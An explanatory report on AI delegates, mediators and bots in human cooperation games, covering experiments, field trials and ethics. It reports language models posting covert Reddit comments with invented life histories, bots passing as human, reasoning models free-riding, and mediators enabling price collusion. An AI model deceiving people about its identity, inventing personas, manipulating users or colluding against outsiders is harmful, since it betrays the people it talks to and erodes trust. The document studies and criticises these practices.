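If Ben hands his decision to the program, Anna earns 2 by doing the same and only 1 by defecting. If he does anything else, she earns the same whether she hands over or defects. Handing over therefore never earns her less than defecting, and the same is true for Ben. The arrangement is stable because neither can gain by backing out if they expect the other to hand over, so Anna has to trust the program but not Ben.

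However, mutual defection is also stable. If Ben is going to defect, Anna gains nothing by letting the mediator act for her. The mediator therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Cooperation through a mediator is harder to sustain in larger groups. In CoopEval's public goods game, three players have 1 point each, and whatever they give to a shared pot grows by half and is split equally among them. They end up with 1.5 each if everyone gives and 1 each if nobody does. If the mediator gives only when all three players delegate their decisions to it, a single player can block cooperation out of distrust or by mistake. The mediator could instead give on behalf of two players when the third refuses to delegate. But those two would then end up with 1 each and the third with 2, so every player would rather be the one who refuses.

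### Language models with mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators with six language models as players. They told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas. The models proposed mediators, voted on the proposals and then decided whether to let the winning mediator choose their move.

The researchers also let the models agree on contracts that set payments between players based on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract could let anyone who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If Anna defects while Ben cooperates, she now earns 1 point instead of 3, so she is better off cooperating.

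The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 percent is what they earn if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game played once, with no help | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Game repeated with the same players | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% |
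| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% |

The mediator did much worse with three players than in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected if a single refusal can block cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to hand over their moves. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that handing over was its best option but still chose partly at random, saying it wanted to "stay unpredictable". Some models also proposed mediators whose rules wouldn't have made cooperation stable. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, both mediators and contracts produced nearly full cooperation across the four games.

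These results are weak evidence about people. The newer models nearly always defected when they had no incentive to cooperate, whereas people usually cooperate to some extent at first. People may also be less willing to delegate their decisions, since most participants in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment preferred to play for themselves even though groups with delegates had done well.

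### Do people know what they have committed to?

A delegate can do well on the five questions about manipulation, since Anna knows it is a program, can inspect its rule and chooses its purpose. The other players may know much less about it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people were less fair and cooperative in two-player games involving a language model. According to a summary of that experiment in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), people tended to delegate to the model when its use wasn't revealed. People may therefore have an incentive to hide their delegates from each other.

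Delegation is voluntary only if people can choose to play for themselves. Participants with delegates in these collective-risk experiments didn't have that choice, and they couldn't stop an agent once a game began. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving people a short period in which to veto a delegate's decision. This would protect a player from unintended actions by the agent, but it would weaken the player's commitment, because the veto could also be used after a disappointing round. Letting people reprogram their agents between games keeps the commitment within each game and limits the damage from a bad choice.

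People can also agree to a rule without understanding its consequences. Participants in the 2025 experiment had to pass a test on the instructions, but those with delegates and three options still overshot the target by 12 units on average. In the Brussels experiment, anyone who chose the agent that always gave 4 risked all 40 of their units. A designer could let people try an agent against several sample groups and see what they would have kept each time.

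A menu of ready-made delegates gives its designer another way to steer people. Four of the five agents in the Brussels experiment contributed in at least some circumstances, so even someone choosing at random would probably have contributed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues labeled the agents with letters and didn't describe any of them as fair or selfish. People who programmed their own agents succeeded about as often as those who chose from the menu, which suggests the menu wasn't the main reason for the groups' success. A less scrupulous designer could call the most generous agent "responsible" or leave out the one that gives nothing. Even a neutral change to the options can matter. Terrucha and colleagues found that people were less likely to give nothing when they could also give 1 or 3 units.

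None of these experiments selected a delegate for people in advance. A default delegate could have more influence than a preset slider, because anyone who doesn't change it accepts it for the whole game. If the default agent gives 2 units a round, a player who leaves it in place can lose 20 units. That may well be a good choice when the risk of loss is 90 percent, but the default still works by relying on people's inattention. Designers can avoid this by selecting nothing in advance and requiring everyone to choose.

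A mediator's rule is public and players are free to refuse it, but when a single refusal blocks cooperation for everyone, the others have a strong reason to pressure anyone who hesitates. The players' consent also doesn't cover people outside the game. In another of CoopEval's dilemmas, two sellers cooperate by both keeping their prices high. With a mediator, the models achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain from doing so. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such cooperation can amount to collusion, which here would be at the expense of customers who never agreed to it.

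## What changes when people know that a machine is involved?

If people cooperate less once they know a machine is involved, anyone who uses an artificial delegate or runs an artificial player or adviser has a reason to hide it. An agent that works only while people take it for a human depends on deception, so it matters how much disclosure would reduce cooperation.

The machine penalty is the tendency to cooperate less with a partner one believes is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. But some experiments find no penalty, and those that do find one support different explanations for it.

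### Bots that did better in disguise

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated what a partner was from what players believed it was. In the study, 698 people played a prisoner's dilemma online for at least 50 rounds, with either another person or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Of the 350 people who played with a person, the researchers told 170 the truth and 180 that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with the bot, they told 188 the truth and 160 that it was human.

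People cooperated 46 percent of the time with the bot and 41 percent with other people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage.

The gap was not clear in the first round, but it appeared in the second, even between partners who had made the same choice, and lasted through round 50. People seem to have given a supposed bot much the same chance as a person at first, then responded less generously to what it did.

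People cooperated less when they knew their partner was a bot, but their cooperation stayed roughly level throughout the game, as it did when they didn't know. When two people played together, cooperation declined as the game went on, and by the end people cooperated with a known bot about as much as with a known human. So the disclosed bot could still stabilize cooperation, though at a mediocre level.

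The bot's algorithm, S++, may have contributed to the drop in cooperation when people knew they were playing with a bot. S++ starts with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target and lowers that target when it earns less, which makes it less likely to keep attempting mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, so their early reluctance to cooperate probably led S++ to stop attempting it sooner.

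As a remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. This made no difference. The advice may well have been sound, since people who cooperated more with the bot also tended to earn more, but it gave players no information about how the bot would respond to them.

### Mistrust or exploitation?

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to let them down, or because they don't mind letting machines down. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested both explanations with games that people played only once. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

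| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (a snowdrift game) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

First players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person. Second players expected cooperation from the AI about as often as from a person (83 percent compared with 79 percent), but less than half as many cooperated with it in return. In the stag hunt, where nobody can gain by defecting against a cooperator, the difference in cooperation between AI and human partners could be due to chance. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI. These results suggest that people cooperated less with the AI because they were willing to exploit it, not because they mistrusted it.

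It is hard to fault these players, because nobody loses money when a player takes 100 points instead of 70 from a program. Karpus and colleagues accept that this may often be the rational choice. But in a public goods game, a bot's group usually includes several people. If Anna keeps her tokens because one member of her group is a program, the other human members also lose their share of those tokens.

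When a machine acts for someone, its partner can also hurt that person directly. Dvorak and colleagues studied this case with 2,905 people in the main part of their experiment. ChatGPT sometimes made a player's decision, but the player still received the payoff. The other player made two choices, one to apply if a person had decided and one if ChatGPT had. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 percent cooperated when a person was deciding and 49 percent when ChatGPT was. People cooperated less with ChatGPT even though a real person would bear the loss. However, making the two choices side by side may have encouraged them to treat the cases differently.

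Cooperation also fell in the stag hunt, from 76 to 70 percent. Exploitation can't explain this drop, because ChatGPT always cooperated in this game, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 units instead of 8. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, which suggests mistrust. The participants in *Algorithm exploitation* may have been more trusting because the researchers had told them the AI was being developed to weigh outcomes much as people do.

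The two causes call for different remedies. An honest account of how a machine behaves could reassure people who mistrust it. People who are willing to exploit it need a reason not to, such as knowing that other people will bear the loss.

### When does the penalty shrink?

The penalty differs between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants' cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner were 41 and 42 percent. Among second players in the trust game, 66 percent cooperated with a person and 56 percent with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

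Those ten points are as large as the penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found, so the Japanese results don't rule out a real penalty. But the American gap in the same role was 41 points, and the difference between the countries was statistically significant. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. So the penalty seems to depend partly on what people feel they owe a machine, which could change as they get used to machines.

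The penalty may also be weaker when people can't see what each player does. The bot's label made almost no difference in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, where players saw only the group's total. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) found a similar result in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*. Each of their 1,997 participants played 11 rounds against 20 scripted opponents and saw how many had cooperated. The researchers told half the participants that their opponents were bots and called them "players" for the other half. The label changed what participants believed about their opponents but changed how often they cooperated by only about 1 percent. However, the less common choice paid best in this game, so it wasn't an ordinary social dilemma.

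Something other than visibility could explain these results. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, two of each participant's three partners were human, so contributing less hurt people, whereas Makovi and colleagues found a penalty when participants in a public goods game believed that all three partners were machines. To find out whether visibility itself matters, an experiment would have to show and hide individual contributions while keeping the mix of people and machines the same.

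People cooperate more with machines that reciprocate, but reciprocity doesn't reliably close the gap with humans. S++ rewarded cooperation, yet people still cooperated less when they knew it was a machine. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments in which 4,171 Americans played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a script described as either a bot or a person. People cooperated more when the script played tit for tat, copying their last move, than when it chose at random. But in the second experiment, the gap in cooperation between partners described as people and those described as bots was wider with tit for tat than with random choices.

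*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* distinguishes how a machine responds to someone's behavior from whether that person sees the response as creating a social obligation. A tit-for-tat program can make defecting unprofitable. Players might also feel that they owed something to a human who played the same way, and that feeling could account for the remaining gap in cooperation.

Conversation is the most promising way to remove the penalty. The fair GPT-4 agents, which drew about as much cooperation as humans did, could exchange messages with their partners, and Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could chat with GPT-5.2. But they had no all-human group without chat, so they can't show that a penalty would have appeared without it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a program's ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, but the players there didn't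 know they were playing with one. Karpus and colleagues mention an openly artificial robot that talked to its partners. Cooperation with the robot was more efficient than cooperation between people, but people cooperated with it less than they did with each other.

People's beliefs about the kind of machine they are playing with may matter too. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), players initially cooperated less with a supposed rule-based AI than with a supposed language model. One player wanted to make a good impression on the language model so that it would learn to cooperate. Players had little emotional reaction when a supposed rule-based program betrayed them, because they thought it was following rules somebody had written. Players can therefore understand the word "machine" differently, and a drop in cooperation measured with one kind of program may not occur with another.

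### Do people treat each other differently afterwards?

An agent could raise contributions in one game and harm cooperation elsewhere. After the ten rounds with a script, Harrell and Traeger had participants play ten more with a new partner, this time a real person. They report the results as odds ratios. If 60 percent of people would otherwise cooperate, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves them to 0.75, so about 43 percent cooperate.

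| What was different about the first partner | Odds ratio for cooperating with the new person, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed bot, not supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Played tit for tat, not random choices | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated, instead of choosing at random | 1.86 | 1.60 |

The second experiment is the better guide because Harrell and Traeger matched people regardless of what kind of partner they had just had. In the first, they matched people who had just had the same kind of partner, so two people who had both played with an uncooperative bot could make each other less cooperative. People in the first experiment who had played with a supposed bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. That difference in suspicion disappeared in the second experiment, but a smaller drop in cooperation remained.

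The label and the strategy had separate effects, so we can combine them. By the second experiment's figures, the odds that someone would cooperate with a new person after playing with a known tit-for-tat bot were about 1.4 times the odds after playing with an erratic human, but only about three-quarters of the odds after playing with a tit-for-tat human. The benefit of a tit-for-tat partner was gone by about the fifth round with the new person, and that of a partner who always cooperated by the third.

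Reduced empathy may be part of the reason. In the second experiment, participants reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human before playing, and those who reported less empathy later cooperated less with the new person. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. But the researchers measured empathy without trying to change it, so something else may explain the connection.

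All participants played with someone else before they played with the human partner. The experiments therefore show that playing with a supposed bot is worse for later cooperation than playing with a supposed person, but not that it is worse than having no earlier partner. The second comparison matters because in many groups an artificial player would be added without replacing anyone.

### When others might be using AI

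Machines may affect cooperation even when people make every decision. Atella-Suri and Kube had people play the standard four-player public goods game once. They told 81 people that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and told 80 others that they couldn't use it themselves but that some group members might. The first group gave 9.53 tokens on average and the second gave 7.39, a fall of 22 percent. (The paper's figure of 29 percent measures the difference against the lower number.)

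The evidence for this difference isn't strong. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted a fall and tested only for that, finding that chance alone would produce one this large about 4 percent of the time. A test for a change in either direction would give about 8 percent.

Their other measurements suggest a reason for the fall. When others might use AI, participants expected them to contribute only slightly less, 7.28 tokens instead of 7.79. But the minimum contribution they thought most people considered appropriate fell from 8.64 to 6.61. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. Conditional cooperators matched others less fully, raising their contribution by about 0.80 tokens instead of 0.94 for each extra token the others gave on average. In a repeated game, weaker matching could make contributions decline faster.

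Players had some reason to be wary. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. A player who knows that others may consult AI, but not which model, has little idea what advice those others are getting. People who could use AI themselves gave even less, 7.06 tokens on average, perhaps because some followed advice to give nothing.

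Dvorak and colleagues found no such effect from uncertainty. In some of their groups, players knew that ChatGPT might have made their partner's decision but couldn't find out whether it had. They expected others to delegate often, yet they behaved about as they did toward people. This experiment was much larger, so its result deserves more weight, but the situations differed. All of its players could delegate decisions to ChatGPT, while Atella-Suri and Kube's participants had just read that the researchers had barred them from a tool that others might be using. That restriction may have made the others seem more distant. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same access and telling only some groups about it.

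### What can experiments that deceive people show about honest use?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues misled 340 of their 698 main participants about their partner. Harrell and Traeger misled everyone who thought their first partner was human. Both had a good reason, because changing what participants are told while keeping the partner the same is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a belief.

A designer who refuses to deceive people can't rely on results from bots that passed as human. The useful comparison is between the 188 people who knew they were playing with a bot and the 170 who knew they were playing with a person. The disclosed bot did worse than the human partners early on and about as well by the end. The finding that bots outperform humans depends on the people who didn't know they were playing with a bot. But Karpus, Dvorak and their colleagues found a machine penalty even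 though they truthfully told participants what kind of partner they had.

A short experiment also shows only what deception achieves before anyone discovers it. People who often met disguised bots would eventually learn about them and might start to doubt every partner. The first of Harrell and Traeger's experiments hints at this: people who had played with a supposed bot became more suspicious of a real person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated less with real humans whom they took for bots. Secret bots could therefore extend the machine penalty to human partners.

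Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might agree to let bots hide what they are. A bot can't ask permission each time without revealing that it's a bot, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen. But the jury knows that it can't see the player, and the screen hides something that shouldn't affect its decision, whereas a conditional cooperator has good reason to want to know whether a contribution came from a person. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in a Nature Middle East (2019) article on the experiment, hopes for "a right to know in most situations".

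A middle course would be to tell people that some partners may be machines without saying which. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce cooperation only slightly. It is more honest than a false label, and players could agree to it beforehand. But it seems to work because people who are unsure treat their partner as human, so it still relies on some of them being wrong about their partner.

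### Identity, aim and method

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one kind of disclosure. Suppose a designer adds a bot to Anna's group:

| Kind of disclosure | What the designer would tell Anna | What experiments have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One member of your group is a program | Many comparisons of labels, mostly in two-player games |
| Aim | I added it to raise the group's contributions | Very little on cooperation |
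| Method | It gives what the rest of you gave on average in the last round | Mostly indirect evidence |

If Anna learns only that the bot is a program, she may suspect that it will exploit her or assume that she can exploit it. Either guess could lower her contribution. The penalty in these experiments may therefore partly reflect how little people knew about the machine, as well as their feelings about machines in general. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues called for tests that tell participants about a bot's ability to learn and its tendency to cooperate. *When Trust Collides* also stresses that a language model's objectives should be clear.

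The closest evidence on disclosing a bot's aims concerns beliefs, not contributions. When Smith and colleagues revealed a chatbot's hidden goal and its tactics together, people's beliefs moved much less toward the goal. People had reason to resist that goal, but someone who learns that a bot is trying to help the group reach a target might resist the bot, ignore it or decide to help.

There is a little more evidence on methods, from the games in which GPT-5.2 stated its rule and from the explained rule for dividing a common pool. But in both cases, something else changed along with the explanation.

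A better test would use one bot with one fixed strategy in a repeated public goods game. Every group would know that the bot was a program and would see its contributions separately from everyone else's. Some groups would also learn its aim, some its method, and some both. If contributions rose when people learned the method, mistrust had probably been holding them back. If contributions fell when people learned the aim, some of them had depended on hiding it.

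## Would these methods work outside the laboratory?

A test like that would still be a game played for small sums. Players in the flood game earned less than a dollar in bonuses, and even those in the original collective-risk game had only 40 euros to lose. Most groups in these experiments had between four and 16 members, and most sessions ended within about an hour. Players usually knew what a contribution cost and what it could achieve. The researchers who ran the agents had nothing to gain from players' contributions. Few real dilemmas share all of these features.

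A method can become useless simply because the group is large. Under the average rule that Fischbacher and Gächter measured, if a bot in a group of four gives 20 tokens instead of 5, each other player gives about 2 more. In a group of 101, the same increase raises the average that the others respond to by only 0.15 tokens, so each gives about 0.06 more.

### What happened to information at scale

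The best evidence on what happens when a method is used outside the laboratory comes from a program that didn't use AI. The company Opower mails households a one-page report comparing their energy use with their neighbors' and suggesting ways to save. Saving energy is partly a social dilemma, since the household bears the inconvenience and everyone benefits from lower emissions. But the household also saves on its bill, so the temptation to free-ride is weaker than in a public goods game.

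*Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons*, a 2018 summary by the research center J-PAL, covers more than 110 randomized trials with 8.6 million American households. Reports that gave households information and social comparisons cut energy use by 1 to 3 percent over seven to 24 months. At a German utility, they cut it by 0.7 percent. If every American household received the reports and the effect held, the country would achieve about 1 percent of the emissions reductions it pledged under the Paris Agreement.

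The effect was small, but when households at three utilities stopped getting reports after two years, they kept saving energy, and the effect shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year. In the laboratory, by contrast, contributions fell at once when Fehr and Gächter removed the option to punish. One reason the savings lasted is that people can buy a more efficient refrigerator, which keeps saving energy even if its owner stops caring about the comparison with neighbors. A study of home sales attributed 35 to 55 percent of the savings to investments of this kind. Players in a contribution game have nothing similar to buy, so the games may understate how long some effects would last.

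In other ways, households behaved much as conditional cooperators do. In the one trial that could separate the report's two parts, comparisons with neighbors worked much better than tips alone. Heavy users generally cut back the most. An Australian trial of a similar email found a risk that light users would consume more after learning their use was below average. Although people can throw a report away, more than a third of participating households in a New York study would have preferred not to get one.

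Early results also overstated later effects. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used detailed data on 508,000 households at Opower's first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for an effect of 1 to 3 percent. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up first, and many had started with the heavy users, who had the most to cut. In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung comparisons on about 300 doors in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at the first ten sites.

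Allcott's result is a reason for caution about every method in this field. Opower had randomized trials at ten sites, a fixed product and good data on its customers, but the forecast was still wrong. Most of the artificial agents have been tested in only one or two experiments each, with students or people who sign up for online studies.

### The first field trials with AI

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI adviser with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. A chatbot sent every student a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use, including a comparison with similar students. For a third of the students, a language model added suggestions based on their habits, recent consumption and earlier replies, and expressed the likely savings in everyday terms.

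Over five weeks, students who got the suggestions cut their electricity use by 32 percent, compared with 14 percent for those who got the report as text and 16 percent for those who got it as an image. The advantage appeared by the second week and lasted until the end. The groups ranked in the same order on hot-water use, but those differences could be due to chance.

The chatbot's extra saving of 18 percentage points came to 0.56 kilowatt-hours a day per room, slightly less than the average of 0.62 per household that J-PAL's *Opower* reports across twelve American utilities. The percentage is far larger than any Opower achieved because a dormitory room uses only about 3 kilowatt-hours a day. The chatbot's saving came on top of any saving from the report. But the electricity result rests on 169 students after exclusions, and the follow-up three months later relied on what students said about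 themselves. No group received similar suggestions without the personalization, so generic ones might have worked as well. And if Allcott's pattern holds, students who volunteer for a conservation study at a leading university will respond more than most people.

The closest field evidence on delegates comes from electric cars. *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) studied a tariff under which an AI system decides when to charge a customer's car, based on the wholesale price of electricity. Randomly chosen customers were offered money to join. Over more than a year, the tariff cut household demand at peak hours by 42 percent, all of which moved to times when power was cheaper and cleaner. Customers could overrule the system but rarely did.

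This delegate had an easier job than one in a public goods game. Customers paid less for electricity when their cars charged at night, so the system served both them and the grid, and nobody had to trust others to do the same. *Show Me the Money!*, a study of car charging without an AI delegate, suggests how much the money matters. Owners in the study responded strongly to payments for charging at better times, while appeals to do the right thing had no detectable effect. When the payments stopped, the owners went back to their old habits.

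Field evidence is missing for the other methods. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added an artificial player to a real shared fund, or to have let an AI planner change people's connections or divide their money in order to raise cooperation. LinkedIn's earlier test changed whom people met, but it measured job outcomes rather than cooperation.

### What people do when AI is optional

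In the collective-risk experiments, participants who were given a delegate had to use it. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a tool they don't like, and Zhu and colleagues show how much that can matter. Their 243 participants bargained in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In each game, everyone had access to one kind of help. An adviser proposed a move, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move itself, and the player could not overrule it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three.

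Roughly a third of participants never used the available AI to make an offer in a given game. Even in games with a delegate, people made about half of the offers themselves. They changed 29 percent of the offers they took from the adviser, usually to make the trade smaller. Only 31 percent revised an offer after hearing from the coach.

Groups of people without AI achieved 54 percent of the possible gains from trade. Access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points, access to a coach less than 3, and access to an adviser less than 1. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weaker than the word "significantly" in the abstract implies. Considered alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, but that figure rises to 10 percent when Zhu and colleagues correct for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

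Players didn't know when someone else's offer came from AI. Zhu and colleagues warn that the gains might disappear if players knew, because they might bargain more defensively. Most operators should disclose their agents, and those that do can't assume they would get the same result. The game also wasn't a standard social dilemma, since both sides had to agree to each trade.

### Can AI help a group agree on its own rules?

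Players in most of these experiments had no say in what the agent was for. An AI mediator could help players choose the agent's purpose together by finding wording that people with different views are willing to support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a mediator, the Habermas Machine, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

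In one system, members of a group write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly the members would endorse each. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Participants found the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and the participants' views often moved closer together. The revised statements also included minority objections.

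Nobody had to contribute anything toward what the group agreed, so the experiment can't show that people would contribute after agreeing. In social dilemmas, its value is for the earlier step of agreeing on rules. A group of irrigators, for example, could use a mediator to write the rule for sharing water, including the penalty for taking too much, and then vote on it. This would provide some of the discussion that a planner trained on votes leaves out.

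Critics object to making consensus the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's 2025 argument that steering a discussion toward consensus conflicts with people's freedom to work out their views together. This matters in a social dilemma, where a vague statement that everyone endorses may hide a disagreement about who should contribute. If the mediator had to state each member's share as a number, agreement would be harder to reach but more valuable.

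*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up on the Habermas Machine, argues that such a system could in principle serve very large groups. It leaves other parts of deliberation to human moderators or separate systems. Participants still have to read, write and come back, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but they could be bound by a compromise without ever hearing the reasons for it.

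People may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if it used AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing any output, so experience might change their minds. Unless it does, the people who take part in AI-mediated deliberation may be mostly those who already like AI, and any common ground found may not extend to others.

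### Agreements between states

Group size is a smaller problem for climate agreements than it seems, because a handful of large emitters produce most of the world's emissions. The greater difficulty is that the players are states. A student who chooses a delegate in a collective-risk game risks her own 40 units, while a head of government commits millions of people who didn't choose the delegate, needs the support of a legislature or a party, and will eventually be replaced by someone who may disagree. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and no program chosen by a president could have prevented these reversals.

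A planner that divides money or imposes penalties needs control of the pool, and no one has that kind of authority over states. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and requires its compliance committee to be non-punitive. Canada withdrew from the earlier Kyoto Protocol when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. The planner could calculate a fair penalty in such a case but couldn't force a country to pay it.

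An artificial player has no emissions to cut, so it could act only as a fund that pays for cuts elsewhere. Governments would have to fill that fund, which is itself a contribution dilemma. The mediators and contracts in CoopEval come closer to what states need, because a pledge to cut emissions if others do the same removes some of the fear of being exploited. But CoopEval's programs carried out every move and payment automatically, whereas a government would still have to act on its pledge.

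Methods that require no authority are the easiest to use outside the laboratory. An adviser could check countries' reported emissions against satellite data or show negotiators what a combination of pledges would achieve. A mediator could draft text for the negotiators. Neither would remove the uncertainty about where dangerous thresholds lie, which was enough to make cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

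### Who sets the aim?

In an experiment, the researcher sets the agent's aim and the game soon ends. An agent used for years will belong to a government, company or platform with its own interests, and that owner can quickly change its instructions. In the flood game, the same language model could be used to argue for giving more or giving less, and the selfish version had a larger effect on groups. A water utility might introduce a chatbot to ask customers to save water during droughts and later use it to discourage complaints about leaks.

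A well-meant aim can also produce rules that nobody would accept. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a planner that set taxes for simulated workers to maximize output multiplied by equality. It set marginal tax rates above 50 percent for everyone and up to 80 percent for workers on lower incomes, and the workers had no way to vote it out.

Training a planner on real people gives them another way to exploit it. Fishers who know that a planner will learn from this year's behavior can act in whatever way will earn them a generous rule next year. Planners that learn by imitating people may also fail when a whole community changes its habits at once, because the earlier data contain nothing like it. Tacchetti and colleagues note that researchers in the field don't consider such planners ready for use, especially for matters such as redistribution or public health.

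### Will the agent itself cooperate?

A delegate or an artificial player that runs on a language model may also free-ride without being asked to. *Corrupted by Reasoning* had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens a round. The instructions explained the rules but set no goal. In each round, the copies could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't.

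| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Choices of 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four models that gave the least are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At one point, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff.

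Reasoning may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their training. o3-mini contributed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting, and only one with o1-preview. The experiment dates from early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

Newer models do not cooperate reliably in every setting. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of Atella-Suri and Kube's 100 trials. The recent models in CoopEval nearly always defected when nothing rewarded cooperation, though Tewolde and colleagues had told them to maximize their own points. GPT-5.2, by contrast, cooperated reliably in a repeated game. A model's behavior evidently depends on the game and the instructions, so an operator has to test the model with the instructions and in the setting it plans to use, and repeat the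 test after every update.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

The clearest case of hidden AI persuasion in a real community began in November 2024. Researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Members didn't know that they were in an experiment or that AI had written the comments. Some comments included invented personal histories, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

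The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the members in April. In an early draft of the results, the researchers claimed that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The moderators complained to the university that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI use and that its members hadn't agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

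The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Members could ignore the comments, but the accounts failed every other test of manipulation, because members didn't know what they were talking to or why, the life stories were false, and nobody had asked their permission. The forum had also become something like a public good, a place where strangers argue in good faith, and the experiment gave members a reason to doubt whether the personal stories they read there came from real people. Using secret bots to raise contributions in a real community would risk the same damage to the trust that cooperation depends on.

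### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates disclosure separately, has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, the technique must distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

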